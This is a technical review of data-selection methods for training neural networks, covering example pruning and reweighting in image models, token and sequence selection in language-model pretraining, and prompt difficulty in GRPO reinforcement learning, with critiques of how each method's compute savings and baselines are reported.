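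The random versions are stronger baselines. One shrinks the random sample by 5% each epoch and needs no scores. Its accuracy is within half a point of the difficulty-based version's, with about a quarter of the computation. The other counts how many examples fall below the threshold and trains on that many random ones. It beat the difficulty-based version in 17 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, though it also trained on more examples each time, which favours it somewhat. Even so, the experiments give little reason to think that dropping easy examples rather than random ones helps.

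The baselines on CIFAR-100 are also weak. Ordinary training of a ResNet-50 for 200 epochs reached 59.8%, whereas *InfoBatch* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reached 80.6% with the same type of network. Dropping data may have partly made up for a poor training setup. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 baseline was a more normal 75.0%, and dropping easy examples raised it to 76.2% with a third of the backward passes, or about two thirds of the computation. A smaller network, MobileNet-V2, lost 3.2 points.

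### Reweighting the examples that stay

Qin and colleagues' InfoBatch avoids the extra forward passes by storing each example's loss from the last time it trained on that example. Before each epoch, it computes the mean of the stored losses and drops a random half of the examples whose loss is below the mean. The remaining examples in that group get an importance weight of 2. In the last eighth of the epochs, InfoBatch trains on all the data.

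Counting the kept easy examples double also makes the average update larger. Suppose 800 of 1,000 examples have below-average losses. The program keeps 400 of them with a weight of 2 and all 200 higher-loss examples with a weight of 1. The epoch now has 40% fewer updates, but the average weight is 1.67, so each update is about 1.67 times as large. Qin and colleagues intend this to make up for the missing updates. The larger updates act much like a higher learning rate, and would do so whichever examples the program dropped.

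InfoBatch's experiments suggest that it matters little which examples are dropped. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, InfoBatch dropped 33% of the examples and matched the 80.6% accuracy of full training. Dropping 33% at random, with the same kind of reweighting and the same return to the full data at the end of training, gave 80.5%. Without the reweighting and the return to full data, choosing examples by loss gave 79.9% and choosing them at random gave 79.7%. The differences between the two ways of choosing are no larger than the variation between runs.

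On ImageNet, InfoBatch cut a ResNet-50 run on eight graphics processors from 17.5 hours to 10.5, with an accuracy of 76.5% against 76.4% for the full run. Choosing the examples took about ten seconds over the whole run. Qin and colleagues did not report ImageNet results for a uniform run shortened to 10.5 hours, or for random dropping with reweighting. Given the CIFAR-100 result, random dropping with reweighting would probably come close to InfoBatch.

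### Tracking how each loss changes

Gan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sample Hardness*, use the history of each example's loss, as OT-CAL does. In their method, LeDAS, the program keeps running averages of the loss and of its change between epochs, and derives three scores:

- hardness, the average loss;
- progress, how fast the loss is falling;
- deterioration, how fast the loss is rising, or zero if it is falling.

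A small network weights each score, and learns from how far the loss on the full dataset falls after each epoch. The program raises the scores of examples it hasn't selected for a long time, then trains on the highest-scoring examples.

ResNet-50 reached 76.4% accuracy when trained on half of ImageNet-1K (1.28 million images) in each epoch, the same as when trained on all of it. The selected half can change every epoch, so the model may still see most of the images during training.

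The reported scoring time is hard to reconcile with the method. At a 60% selection rate, Gan and colleagues report 84.9 GPU-hours, against 140 for full training, and 0.114 hours of elapsed time for selection. The method needs the loss on every training image after each epoch, and those forward passes would take about a third as long as ordinary training, or 5.8 of the full run's 17.5 hours. If the program makes these passes, total computation is about 93% of full training at a 60% selection rate and 83% at a 50% rate. The program could reuse stored losses instead, but those would be out of date for the images it had left out.

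Gan and colleagues also report no ImageNet baseline with random dropping or shorter training. In their results for another network, Swin-Base, accuracy stays between 84.0% and 84.2% whether each epoch uses 20% of the images or all of them. Since the amount of data affects accuracy so little, dropping images at random might work just as well, and a baseline is needed to check this.

The Tiny ImageNet comparison includes training on a fresh random half of the examples in each epoch. This scored 42.8%, compared with 45.0% for full training and 49.1% for LeDAS, whose gain was far larger than InfoBatch's. However, selecting by hardness alone gave 48.0%, by progress alone 48.2% and by deterioration alone 49.0%. Progress and deterioration favour opposite examples, so much of the gain probably comes from something these versions share rather than from the choice of score. In object detection and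 image segmentation, LeDAS beat random selection by only 0.1 to 0.6 points.

Gan and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on half of the examples in each round, and matched or beat full-data training on five benchmarks. They gave both methods the same number of training steps, so the comparison tests accuracy, not savings in computation. Some of the gains are tiny in absolute terms, such as the rise from 36.67% to 40% on AIME 2024, which is one more correct answer in a mathematics contest with 30 problems.

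### Pruning before training

Deleting examples before the main training run requires scores from an earlier run. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) count how often the model forgets each example, meaning that it misclassifies an example it had previously got right. The model forgets some examples repeatedly and others never, and they found that they could omit a significant share of the training data without losing accuracy.

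Counting these events takes a long training run. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) instead scores each example by its error early in training, averaged over ten networks. This error uses the same output signal as Katharopoulos and Fleuret's last-layer bound. Removing the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 slightly improved accuracy, and removing the lowest-scoring quarter of CIFAR-100 did not reduce it.

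Whether this saves computation depends on how many models will use the pruned data. Let S be the cost of scoring as a share of one full training run, f the fraction of examples kept, and m the number of models trained on them for the usual number of epochs. Pruning saves computation only if

S < m · (1 − f)

Training ten networks for 20 epochs each takes 200 epochs, which is a typical length for one full run on CIFAR-10. If the program then keeps half of the data, S is 1 and each later model saves half a run. Pruning breaks even at the second model. If only one model is trained, scoring and training together take 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary training. Paul and colleagues found that the scores also work for other architectures and training settings, so reusing them in a long search for good settings could save enough computation to make up for the scoring. Scores from a single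 network would take less computation, but they worked less well.

A small proxy model can make pruning worthwhile even for one run. Stanford DAWN's *Selection via Proxy* used a 20-layer network to select half of CIFAR-10 for training a 164-layer one, favouring images with uncertain predictions. The proxy took 26 minutes to train, but total time still fell from 3 hours 49 minutes to 2 hours 23 minutes, with no loss of accuracy in the large model. The 1.6-times speedup includes the time spent on scoring, but it is measured against a full-length run rather than a shortened one.

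In *Repeated Random Sampling for Minimizing the Time-to-Accuracy of Learning*, Okanovic, Waleffe and colleagues (2023) supplied a kind of baseline that had been missing for 22 pruning methods. It trains on a new random subset each epoch and shortens the learning-rate schedule to fit. If it uses every example once before repeating any, this is ordinary training with fewer epochs. With a tenth of CIFAR-10 per epoch, accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 83.9% from stopping a long schedule early.

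On ImageNet, drawing a random tenth of the training data each epoch gave a ResNet-18 66% accuracy, 11 points above the best pruning method and 3.5 points below full training, which took nine times as long. Many of the pruning methods first had to train a model to score the examples, which took about 250 minutes. Training then took 400 minutes on a tenth of the data and 40 minutes on a hundredth.

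A model trained on fresh random subsets eventually sees far more of the data than one trained on a fixed subset. Someone who already has the full dataset and wants only one model therefore has little reason to prune the dataset first. A fixed subset makes more sense when storage is limited or many models will share it.

### Hard examples and the amount of data

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) studied which examples to keep when pruning the training data of a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Examples are harder the closer they are to the true boundary. Keeping the hardest examples beat random pruning when data was plentiful, but did worse when data was scarce, and keeping the easiest was then better. They found the same pattern when they trained a ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-10.

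Suppose a line divides red and blue points on a sheet of paper. After a thousand points, the line's rough position is clear. Another red point deep in the red area adds nothing, but a point next to the line can rule out a small tilt. After only four points, even the line's general direction is unclear, and points far from it on either side help more in finding it.

In the theory, heavier pruning of ever larger datasets can make the error fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. This doesn't account for the resources needed to collect and score the discarded examples. The exponential fall also requires a good ranking of examples by difficulty. If the scoring model's decision boundary is 10 degrees off, keeping less than 24% of a large dataset brings no further improvement. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

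The gains on ImageNet were much smaller. Sorscher and colleagues tested several published scores, and only a few matched full training after removing a fifth of the images. One of the best, which measures how much the model must memorize an image to get it right, takes a lot of compute. They developed a score that takes less, which groups similar images without using labels and treats those far from the centre of their group as hard. All of the scores made the classes less balanced, so the researchers had to restore some balance for pruning to work.

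Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, gives a sharper result for linear models with N inputs, and so N parameters, and P training examples. When P is much larger than N, pruning can improve the error rate from P^(-1/2) to P^(-1). Halving the error then takes twice as many examples instead of four times as many. The best strategy keeps only about 2N examples, close to the boundary. The result depends on several assumptions:

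- the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, equally spread in every direction;
- the label depends only on the side of a flat boundary, with no mistakes, and the test data follow the same rule;
- training uses the squared loss with almost no regularization;
- the program ranks examples by their distance from the true boundary.

The last assumption is the most demanding, because a program that knew the true boundary would not need to train a classifier.

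The squared loss explains much of the improvement. It penalizes any output other than 1 for one class and −1 for the other, but a linear model's output grows with distance from its boundary. The model therefore can't output 1 for both a near and a far example, and the remaining errors tilt the boundary at random. If all the kept examples lie at almost the same distance from the boundary, the model can fit them nearly perfectly. The thinnest band containing 2N examples is near the boundary, where examples are densest.

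With 40 inputs and 40,000 examples, Dohmatob's formulas give an error of about 0.76% when the model trains on everything and 0.023% when it trains on the best 80 examples. The ideal band leaves a small gap next to the boundary, where distances vary a lot in relative terms. Keeping the closest examples instead gives the same rate, but the error is about 15% higher.

However, the same formulas give a rate of P^(-1) for a thin band one standard deviation from the boundary, with an error about 1.65 times that of the ideal band. So under these assumptions, keeping examples at similar distances from the boundary is enough for the faster rate, and choosing harder ones only improves the constant factor in the error. The perceptron that Sorscher and colleagues analysed also reaches P^(-1) without pruning. The theorem shows that pruning can correct a weakness of the squared loss, but not that hard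 examples are the best choice for classifiers in general.

Dohmatob also covers the opposite case, with far more inputs than examples. The best strategy is then to keep the easiest 54% of examples, again if the ranking is perfect. Each example moves the model in the right direction in proportion to its distance from the boundary, while adding about the same amount of noise in every other direction. The benefit is small, with error falling from about 47.5% to 47.1% at 100 inputs per example. If the ranking is poor, the model should train on all the examples.

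### Keeping some easy examples

Heavy pruning can make data scarce. In *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often a model misclassified them after previously classifying them correctly, then removed the images with the lowest counts. This beat random pruning when they removed up to half of the images, but at 90% its accuracy was 45 percentage points lower.

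| Images removed | Random | Most forgotten kept | Strata only | Hardest removed only | Both (CCS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94.3% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 91.5% | 95.4% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 88.5% | 95.0% |
| 70% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 90.8% | 85.6% | 93.0% |
| 80% | 88.0% | 62.7% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 90.9% |
| 90% | 79.0% | 34.0% | 59.4% | 80.6% | 85.7% |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to poor coverage. Typical images tend to be easy, so a small set of hard images may contain nothing similar to much of the test data. To check, they measured the average distance from a test image to the nearest training image, using a trained network's internal features. With 90% of the training images pruned, this distance was 0.589 for a random subset and 0.631 for the most forgotten images.

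Their remedy, CCS, first removes the hardest images, which are more likely to be mislabeled. It then divides the remaining range of scores into 50 strata of equal width and draws the same number of images from each. If a stratum has too few, the others make up the shortfall. Easy images are concentrated in a few crowded strata, so CCS keeps fewer of them than random sampling would, but it always keeps some. The table shows that heavy pruning needs both steps. The share of hardest images to remove rises with the pruning rate, and Zheng and colleagues had to find it by trial and error.

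CCS doesn't save computation in these experiments, because its scores come from a full training run and training on each subset then uses the same 40,000 updates as training on the full dataset. In separate experiments by Okanovic and colleagues, ordinary training with a tenth of the usual updates reached 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, six percentage points more than CCS with a fixed tenth of the images. CCS is better suited to building a small permanent dataset than to training one model quickly.

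*SLAP* (Zou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) divides each batch into strata by loss while fine-tuning language models to follow instructions. It runs a forward pass on the batch and draws examples with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their loss, so an example with a loss of 4 is 20 times as likely to be drawn first as one with a loss of 1. It counts how many of the drawn examples fall into each range of losses, then selects that many from each range, choosing examples whose last-layer gradients differ as much as possible.

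Zou and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets, with 70% of the examples pruned. They report BLEU-4 scores, which measure how closely the generated text matches a reference.

| Method | Fiction dialogue | Translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.4 | 31.5 | 22.1 |
| Highest loss | 10.4 | 24.5 | 27.0 |
| InfoBatch | 13.2 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
| CCS | 13.0 | 32.9 | 26.2 |
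| SLAP | 13.7 | 32.2 | 27.1 |

Choosing the examples with the highest losses was the worst method on two datasets and almost the best on the third. SLAP was at or near the top on all three, so mixing easy and hard examples seems to be the safer choice when it's unclear which kind of dataset is being used. SLAP's lead over random selection was large only for question answering.

The methods in this table used equal numbers of training examples but unequal amounts of computation. Zou and colleagues count SLAP's forward pass on every candidate, but their formula omits the gradient comparisons. Even with those comparisons left out of the count, keeping 30% of the examples with SLAP takes at least as much computation as training on a random 53%.

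## Selection in language-model pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens. It usually takes far more computation than fine-tuning, so even a small percentage reduction would save a lot of computation. But several of the methods that work on images are hard to apply to pretraining.

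Pretraining datasets are so large that a model usually sees each piece of text only once. Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues point out in *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) that this rules out methods that store an example's loss until its next appearance, such as Loshchilov and Hutter's ranked list. Keeping a record for every sample would also take too much memory. Scores must therefore come from the current batch, a second model or simple features of the text.

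Text also has no clean label, because the target is whatever word the writer used, and even a perfect model couldn't always predict it. A high loss may mean that a passage contains a rare fact or that it is garbage. In a forum post about an algebra problem, for example, the poster's follower count can be harder to predict than the algebra.

A language model produces a separate loss for every token, so a training program can select individual tokens within a document. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens while they continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. The loss fell noticeably on only 26% of the tokens. It stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%.

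### Why dropping tokens saves little per step

Token-level selection removes some tokens from the loss, but the model still has to process the whole sequence, because each token is context for the ones after it. The backward pass doesn't get much shorter either. If training uses the loss on the tenth token but not on the ninth, the gradient from the tenth still passes back through the model's internal representation of the ninth.

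Dropping a token's loss could mainly let the program skip that token's backward pass through the output layer, which turns each representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This layer holds almost a third of the 124 million parameters in the smallest version of GPT-2, so dropping a tenth of the losses would save about 2% of the computation in an update. In the version with 1.5 billion parameters, it would save less than 1%.

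Token selection saves computation only if it reduces the number of updates. If the program ranks tokens by the current model's own loss, scoring adds almost no computation, because the training step already computes that loss. A reference model of the same size adds a forward pass, so each update takes 4 units of computation instead of 3. The run then has to reach its target in less than 75% of the usual number of updates, and the threshold is lower still when the reference model's training is counted.

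### Rho-1 and its reference model

Rho-1 scores each token by its reducible loss, which is the current model's loss minus a reference model's. Lin and colleagues call this excess loss. Rho-1 trains on the highest-scoring 60% of tokens in each batch for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral-7B. A follower count is hard to predict, so its loss is high under both models and its excess loss is small. A step in an algebraic argument scores higher if the reference model can predict it and the current model can't yet.

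Rho-1 trains its reference model on a curated dataset instead of a random held-out sample. For mathematics, Lin and colleagues collected 0.5 billion tokens, some generated by GPT models and some selected by people. They trained the reference model on these for three epochs, starting from the same base model as the learner. The table shows average accuracy in percent after each learner had trained on 15 billion tokens of web mathematics.

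| Learner | Reference model | Training on all tokens | Training on selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | Same size, curated mathematics | 21.6 | 38.1 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Same size, curated mathematics | 55.8 | 66.2 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | TinyLlama | 43.5 | 44.4 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | Same size, the web mathematics itself | 21.5 | 24.8 |

The gain of 16.5 points in the first row is very large for a selection method, but much of it probably comes from the curated data. Part of that data is in the style of MetaMath, a collection of questions rewritten from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, two of the benchmarks in the average. Selecting with the reference model therefore gives the learner more of the kind of text that helps on these tests. The main comparison doesn't include the reference model itself, or a learner trained on web and curated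 text together without scoring. Either would help show how much the selection added.

The last row supports this explanation. Without curated data, the best of many settings gained only 3.3 points. Those runs also used a different rule, which kept tokens that the reference model predicted well and with confidence, and so avoided hard tokens. Keeping only half of the tokens by either measure gave worse results than training on all of them.

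Lin and colleagues also tested their method on general text. TinyLlama processed 80 billion tokens of web pages, code and mathematics, using a reference model trained on 1.9 billion tokens from open datasets, including collections of instructions and answers. Its average score over 15 benchmarks was 6.8 points higher than when it was trained on every token. Most of the text was already in TinyLlama's original training data, so the result doesn't show how the method would work on a new model.

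The published token counts include only the selected tokens, such as 9 billion of the 15 billion that TinyLlama processed, and leave out the reference model's computation. Lin and colleagues report reaching the baseline's accuracy 5 to 10 times faster on mathematics. If this means 5 to 10 times fewer tokens processed, then counting the reference model's training and forward passes reduces the speedup to about 2.7 to 4.3 times. That would still be a large speedup, but for a model with a narrow purpose, whose loss on unselected tokens rose significantly during training. Lin and colleagues caution that they tested no model above 7 billion parameters, and that much larger models might learn to ignore the noise without token selection.

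### ESLM

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *ESLM*, select hard tokens without a reference model. Each update has two stages:

1. The program runs a batch of sequences through only the first one to three layers of the model, scores each sequence and discards the lowest scorers.
2. The full model processes the remaining sequences, and the program drops the lowest-scoring tokens from the loss.

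Both stages use a threshold called value at risk, a term from finance. At α = 0.1, the threshold is the score that 90% of the batch exceeds, and the program keeps that 90%. Bal and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.5 and found 0.1 to 0.2 a good compromise. At those values, the program discards a much smaller share of examples than RHO-LOSS, which keeps one candidate in ten.

The score can be the loss or the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its prediction over the vocabulary. If the model is confident and wrong, the loss is high but the entropy is low. In the passages Bal and colleagues examined, both versions favoured names, foreign words and technical terms, while the entropy version also kept more punctuation and common words. An adaptive version raises α when the average score of the hardest tokens falls and lowers it when that average rises.

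The tests covered GPT-2 models with 124 million, 350 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The models trained on SlimPajama-6B, a mixture of about 6 billion tokens from web pages, books, code and other sources. The batch size and last checkpoint of the smallest baseline imply about 20 billion training tokens, so it must have trained on much of the text several times. The results therefore don't purely reflect training on text used only once.

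The next table shows the computation and time the 124-million-parameter model needed to reach a loss of 2.60 on held-out text. Bal and colleagues' figures for Rho-1 include the reference model's forward passes but not its training.

| Method | Computation relative to standard training | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on all tokens | 1.00 | 5.3 |
| ESLM, both stages, scored by loss | 0.84 | 9.9 |
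| ESLM, sequence stage only | 0.85 | |
| ESLM, token stage only | 0.98 | |
| Fixed rule that drops the lowest-scoring tenth | 0.98 | |
| Rho-1 | 1.12 | 17.9 |
| GREATS | 3.51 | 99.9 |
| Random tokens | 3.98 | |

Almost all of ESLM's saving comes from discarding whole sequences. Adding token selection increases the saving by only one percentage point, as one would expect if dropping tokens barely shortens an update. Bal and colleagues report a saving of 22.5% over standard training at 350 million parameters. A 774-million-parameter version also trained to match a smaller model's predictions saved 34%, but some of that saving may be due to the smaller model.

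The comparison with random selection is hard to interpret. Bal and colleagues conclude that the choice of tokens matters, because random selection needed four times as much computation as standard training. But dropping a random tenth of the tokens is much like using a batch that is a tenth smaller, which shouldn't quadruple the computation. The paper does not state what share the random version dropped. It may have been far more than a tenth, or something else may have gone wrong. A fair test would drop the same share of sequences and tokens at random as the selective run and use the same learning-rate schedule.

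The shallow scoring pass may also take more computation than expected, because getting a loss after one layer still requires running the output layer. In the smallest GPT-2, these two layers together take about 37% of a forward pass, or 12% of an ordinary update. Discarding one sequence in ten saves only 10%, so ESLM would need fewer updates to save any computation at this size. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same scoring would take only about 2% of an update, so a net saving is more likely in larger models.

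ESLM took almost twice as long as standard training, despite its lower operation count. Bal and colleagues attribute this to hardware that handles irregular computation badly. Their software also sets the gradients of dropped tokens to zero, which saves no time because processors take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Someone renting these processors by the hour would therefore pay more for ESLM.

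The effect on downstream accuracy was small. At 124 million parameters, the loss-based version of ESLM averaged 39.4% over nine tasks, compared with 38.5% for standard training. At 774 million parameters, on the same mixture, ESLM averaged 43.6% and standard training 43.8%. These averages use each model's best score on each task during training, which makes small differences even less reliable.

Rho-1 did poorly in this test, where its reference model was an ordinary GPT-2 trained on the same text, without the curated data that probably produced most of Rho-1's original gain. Rho-1 still seems to have needed about 12% to 16% fewer updates than standard training, but the extra forward passes took more computation than this saved.

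### Weighting whole sequences

Sow and colleagues keep every sequence and change how much each one counts. They rescale the losses in a batch to a range from −α to α (here α sets the width of the range) and turn each rescaled loss h into a score s. Their LinUpper rule is

s = min(h + α, α)

The score rises with the loss up to the middle of the range and then stays flat, so a garbled document can't dominate the batch. The weights are proportional to exp(s/r), where r controls how uneven they are. With α = 1, a sequence at or above the midpoint counts 2.7 times as much as the easiest one when r = 1, and 7.4 times as much when r = 0.5. Training starts with a large r, which makes the weights nearly equal, and lowers it over time.

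Sow and colleagues prove that giving less weight to low-loss examples tightens the bound on the remaining error, provided that no example gets more than twice its uniform weight. The theorem assumes convex losses that a single set of parameters can minimize on every example. Deep networks don't have convex losses, so the theorem is only a motivation for the rule. They also compared reweighting with ordinary equal-weight training on models from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, and found that giving less weight to low-loss examples tended to work best and sped up convergence.

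This method needs no extra forward passes, so its overhead is close to zero. Every sequence still goes through a full update, so the method saves computation only if training needs fewer updates, but even a small reduction would be a net saving.

### Predicting difficulty without a scoring pass

*Predictive Batch Scheduling* (Rasal, 2026) tries to choose hard sequences before the model processes them. A linear formula predicts each sequence's loss from four features: the average frequency of its tokens, its length, the variety of its vocabulary and its share of rare tokens. The program refits the formula every 100 updates using recent losses. It then sorts 1,000 waiting sequences into thirds by predicted loss and draws 57% of the training data from the hardest third, 29% from the middle and 14% from the easiest.

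Counting tokens takes almost no computation, so this approach would remove the main obstacle to selecting candidates by loss, but the experiment gives little evidence that it works. Rasal trained a model with 130 million parameters on about 160 million tokens (10,000 updates of about 16,000 tokens each) and compared it with one trained using uniform sampling. The reported "6–13% faster convergence" is a 6% to 13% lower evaluation loss after the same number of updates. It doesn't show how much sooner the model reached a given loss.

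The final evaluation losses, 0.0050 with selection and 0.0053 without, are also implausibly low. A loss of 0.005 corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 99.5%, which no model of this size could do on ordinary text. The run covered only 55% of one epoch, so repeated training on the same sequences can't explain the low losses. The text may be extremely repetitive, or a mistake in the code may have given the model access to the answers. In either case, the result is weak evidence of how selection affects normal pretraining.

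The formula was also a weak predictor of the actual loss. The correlation between the two was 0.44 at the last checkpoint, so the formula explained about 19% of the variation. At 6,000 updates the correlation was 0.001, yet the reported advantage over uniform sampling was 11%.

### Filtering by perplexity

Developers can also select data once, before training, by filtering documents by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens. Developers compute each document's perplexity with a small reference model and keep the documents that fall within a chosen range.

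The effect of perplexity filtering depends on which range of perplexity it keeps. Keeping documents with low perplexity under a model trained on clean text removes garbage, but also unusual writing. Keeping documents with high perplexity retains unusual writing, but also garbage. Keeping the middle of the range avoids both boilerplate and gibberish, but can lose rare knowledge. None of these filters measures what the model being trained still has to learn.

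Scoring takes little computation if the reference model is small. If it has a tenth of the learner's parameters, scoring each candidate adds about a thirtieth of the computation of an ordinary update, and other training runs can reuse the scores. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes perplexity pruning as a simple signal that remains competitive with newer methods.

### Difficulty or usefulness

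OPUS chooses sequences by how much they should improve the model on a target set, whether or not they are hard. The target set consists of documents from the pretraining data that resemble the validation questions of chosen benchmarks. The score of a candidate sequence is

η · (u · g) − η² · (u · G)

where η is the learning rate, u is the candidate's gradient after the optimizer has rescaled it, g is the gradient on the target documents, and G is the sum of the rescaled gradients already chosen for the batch. The first term is high when training on the candidate should lower the loss on the target documents. The second lowers the score of a candidate that would repeat the effect of earlier choices. The program then draws sequences at random, favouring high scores, so that noise in the estimates doesn't decide everything.

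Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of filtered web text. In their main comparison, OPUS beat random selection by an average of 2.2 points across ten benchmarks. They also report that OPUS reduced computation eightfold for the larger model and gave better results than training on 200 billion tokens without selection.

The main comparisons use the same number of tokens for updates and treat scoring as a separate overhead of 4.7%. The program keeps this overhead low by scoring only 512 tokens of each candidate. The figure is plausible for the smaller model, which trains on sequences of 24,576 tokens. The larger model's sequences are a quarter as long, so scoring should add more than 10% if the program keeps half of its candidates. That would still be small compared with an eightfold saving.

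The choice of target is a bigger reason for caution, because OPUS steers training towards documents that resemble the benchmarks used to evaluate it. This is reasonable for a developer who cares about the skills those benchmarks test, but the results may overstate the improvement on other tasks. Rho-1 has the same limitation. Its score also favours updates that move the learner towards a model trained on curated data, so the two methods are more alike than they appear from their formulas.

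The results suggest that an example's usefulness matters more than its difficulty. Rho-1's gain was five times as large with curated data as without it. ESLM, which relies on difficulty alone, saved some computation but no time, and the earlier BERT retests found no benefit from selection by loss. But selecting for a target set doesn't always work. GREATS also chooses examples by their expected effect on validation data, but it needed 3.5 times as much computation as standard training in Bal and colleagues' test. That test used a validation batch only half the size of the training batch, and Wang and colleagues argue that a noisy target makes the rankings unstable.

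Giving high-loss text less weight sometimes helps. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the training data into domains and multiply each domain's loss by a weight inversely proportional to the square root of its average loss. Their method, LARE, leaves the number of tokens from each domain unchanged. They motivate it with a simplified model in which text with a higher unavoidable loss also has noisier gradients.

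In a test with 30 billion tokens, LARE gave mathematics about 2.3 times the weight of general-knowledge text, which implies that the knowledge text had about five times the loss. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was then trained with LARE on 240 billion tokens of knowledge, mathematics and code. It scored 17.1 points higher on GSM8K, 9.0 higher on MATH and 0.8 higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than a model trained on the same mixture without weights. Updating the weights takes almost no computation. However, each result comes from a single run, and in the 30-billion-token test, simply doubling the weight of mathematics throughout training worked about as well.

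This doesn't directly contradict Sow and colleagues, who compare individual sequences. But if one domain has five times the loss of another, a rule that favours high losses in a mixed batch will mostly favour that domain, whether or not its hard passages are useful. Comparing losses within each domain would avoid this.

*Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* (2026) also uses a criterion other than difficulty. Its proposed method, ADAPT, adjusts each sample's weight during training using similarity-based measures of quality. According to *DataFlex*, ADAPT compares the sample's embedding with those of a validation set.

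### What developers have published

Developers have described filtering data before training in more detail than selecting it during training. Wang and colleagues write that most large-scale pretraining relies on filters that score documents once, such as the classifiers used to build FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Sow and colleagues describe the usual procedure as curating data heavily and then sampling it uniformly.

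Rho-1 has authors at Microsoft, OPUS at Alibaba's Qwen team and LARE at ByteDance, but their experiments use models with at most 8 billion parameters. In OPUS's largest test, which continued the training of Qwen3-8B on scientific text, 0.5 billion selected tokens gave better results than 3 billion tokens without selection. These experiments don't show whether the companies use selection to pretrain their main models.

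## Choosing prompts in reinforcement learning for reasoning

After pretraining, developers often improve a language model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model writes several complete answers, called rollouts, to a prompt such as a competition problem or a programming task. A program checks each rollout against the known result or a set of tests and gives it a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. The pass rate, the share of the model's rollouts on a prompt that are correct, replaces the loss as the measure of difficulty.

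Many of these systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, or a variant of it. GRPO compares each rollout only with the others on the same prompt. In a group of n rollouts, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the average is 0.25, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.62 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.54. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

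### Silent groups

If all the rollouts in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The group is then silent, meaning that it adds nothing to the gradient. For a prompt with pass rate p, the probability of a silent group is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives this probability for groups of eight, along with the average number of rollouts needed to get one group that isn't silent.

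| Pass rate | Chance of a silent group | Variance of the reward, p(1 − p) | Rollouts per useful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.25 | 8 |
| 90% | 43% | 0.09 | 14 |
| 5% | 66% | 0.048 | 24 |
| 1% | 92% | 0.010 | 104 |

Prompts of medium difficulty give the most signal because GRPO needs a correct answer to compare with a wrong one. If a prompt's pass rate is p, the chance that one of two rollouts is correct and the other wrong is 2p(1 − p), which is highest at a pass rate of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, prove that dividing by the standard deviation gives every group with both correct and wrong answers the same sum of squared advantages, which is 7 for eight rollouts. By that measure, a group with one correct answer counts as much as a group with four, and difficulty only affects how likely a group is to give no signal because its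 answers are all correct or all wrong. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* adds up the absolute advantages instead, which gives 7.5 for four correct answers and 4.9 for one. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Train at the Moving Edge*, measured the gradients directly and found that they were largest at medium difficulty, especially on prompts where the model's next-token predictions were uncertain.

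The hardest prompts are often useless in reinforcement learning. In supervised training, a labelled photograph gives a gradient even if the model can't classify it, because the label supplies the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce the right answer itself, so no sampling rule can get a gradient from a prompt with a pass rate of zero. Some of these prompts may also have a wrong reference answer, like a mislabelled image.

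Silent groups, in which the attempts all fail or all succeed, are common. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* tested the small language model Qwen3-1.7B on 37,970 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. The model never solved 34% of them and always solved 17%, so about half of the groups were silent. During training with uniform sampling, raising the number of attempts per prompt from eight to 32 reduced the share of silent groups from 48% to 31%, but required four times as much generation.

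### Where the computation goes

In supervised training, scoring an example takes about a third as much computation as training on it. In reinforcement learning, measuring a prompt's difficulty directly requires generating answers to it, which is also the most time-consuming part of training. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, timed one training step on a single graphics processor. For a model with 7 billion parameters, generating answers took 60% of the time and updating the parameters took 14%. For a model with 1.5 billion, the shares were 76% and 7%. Most of the remaining time went to computing the probabilities of the finished answers.

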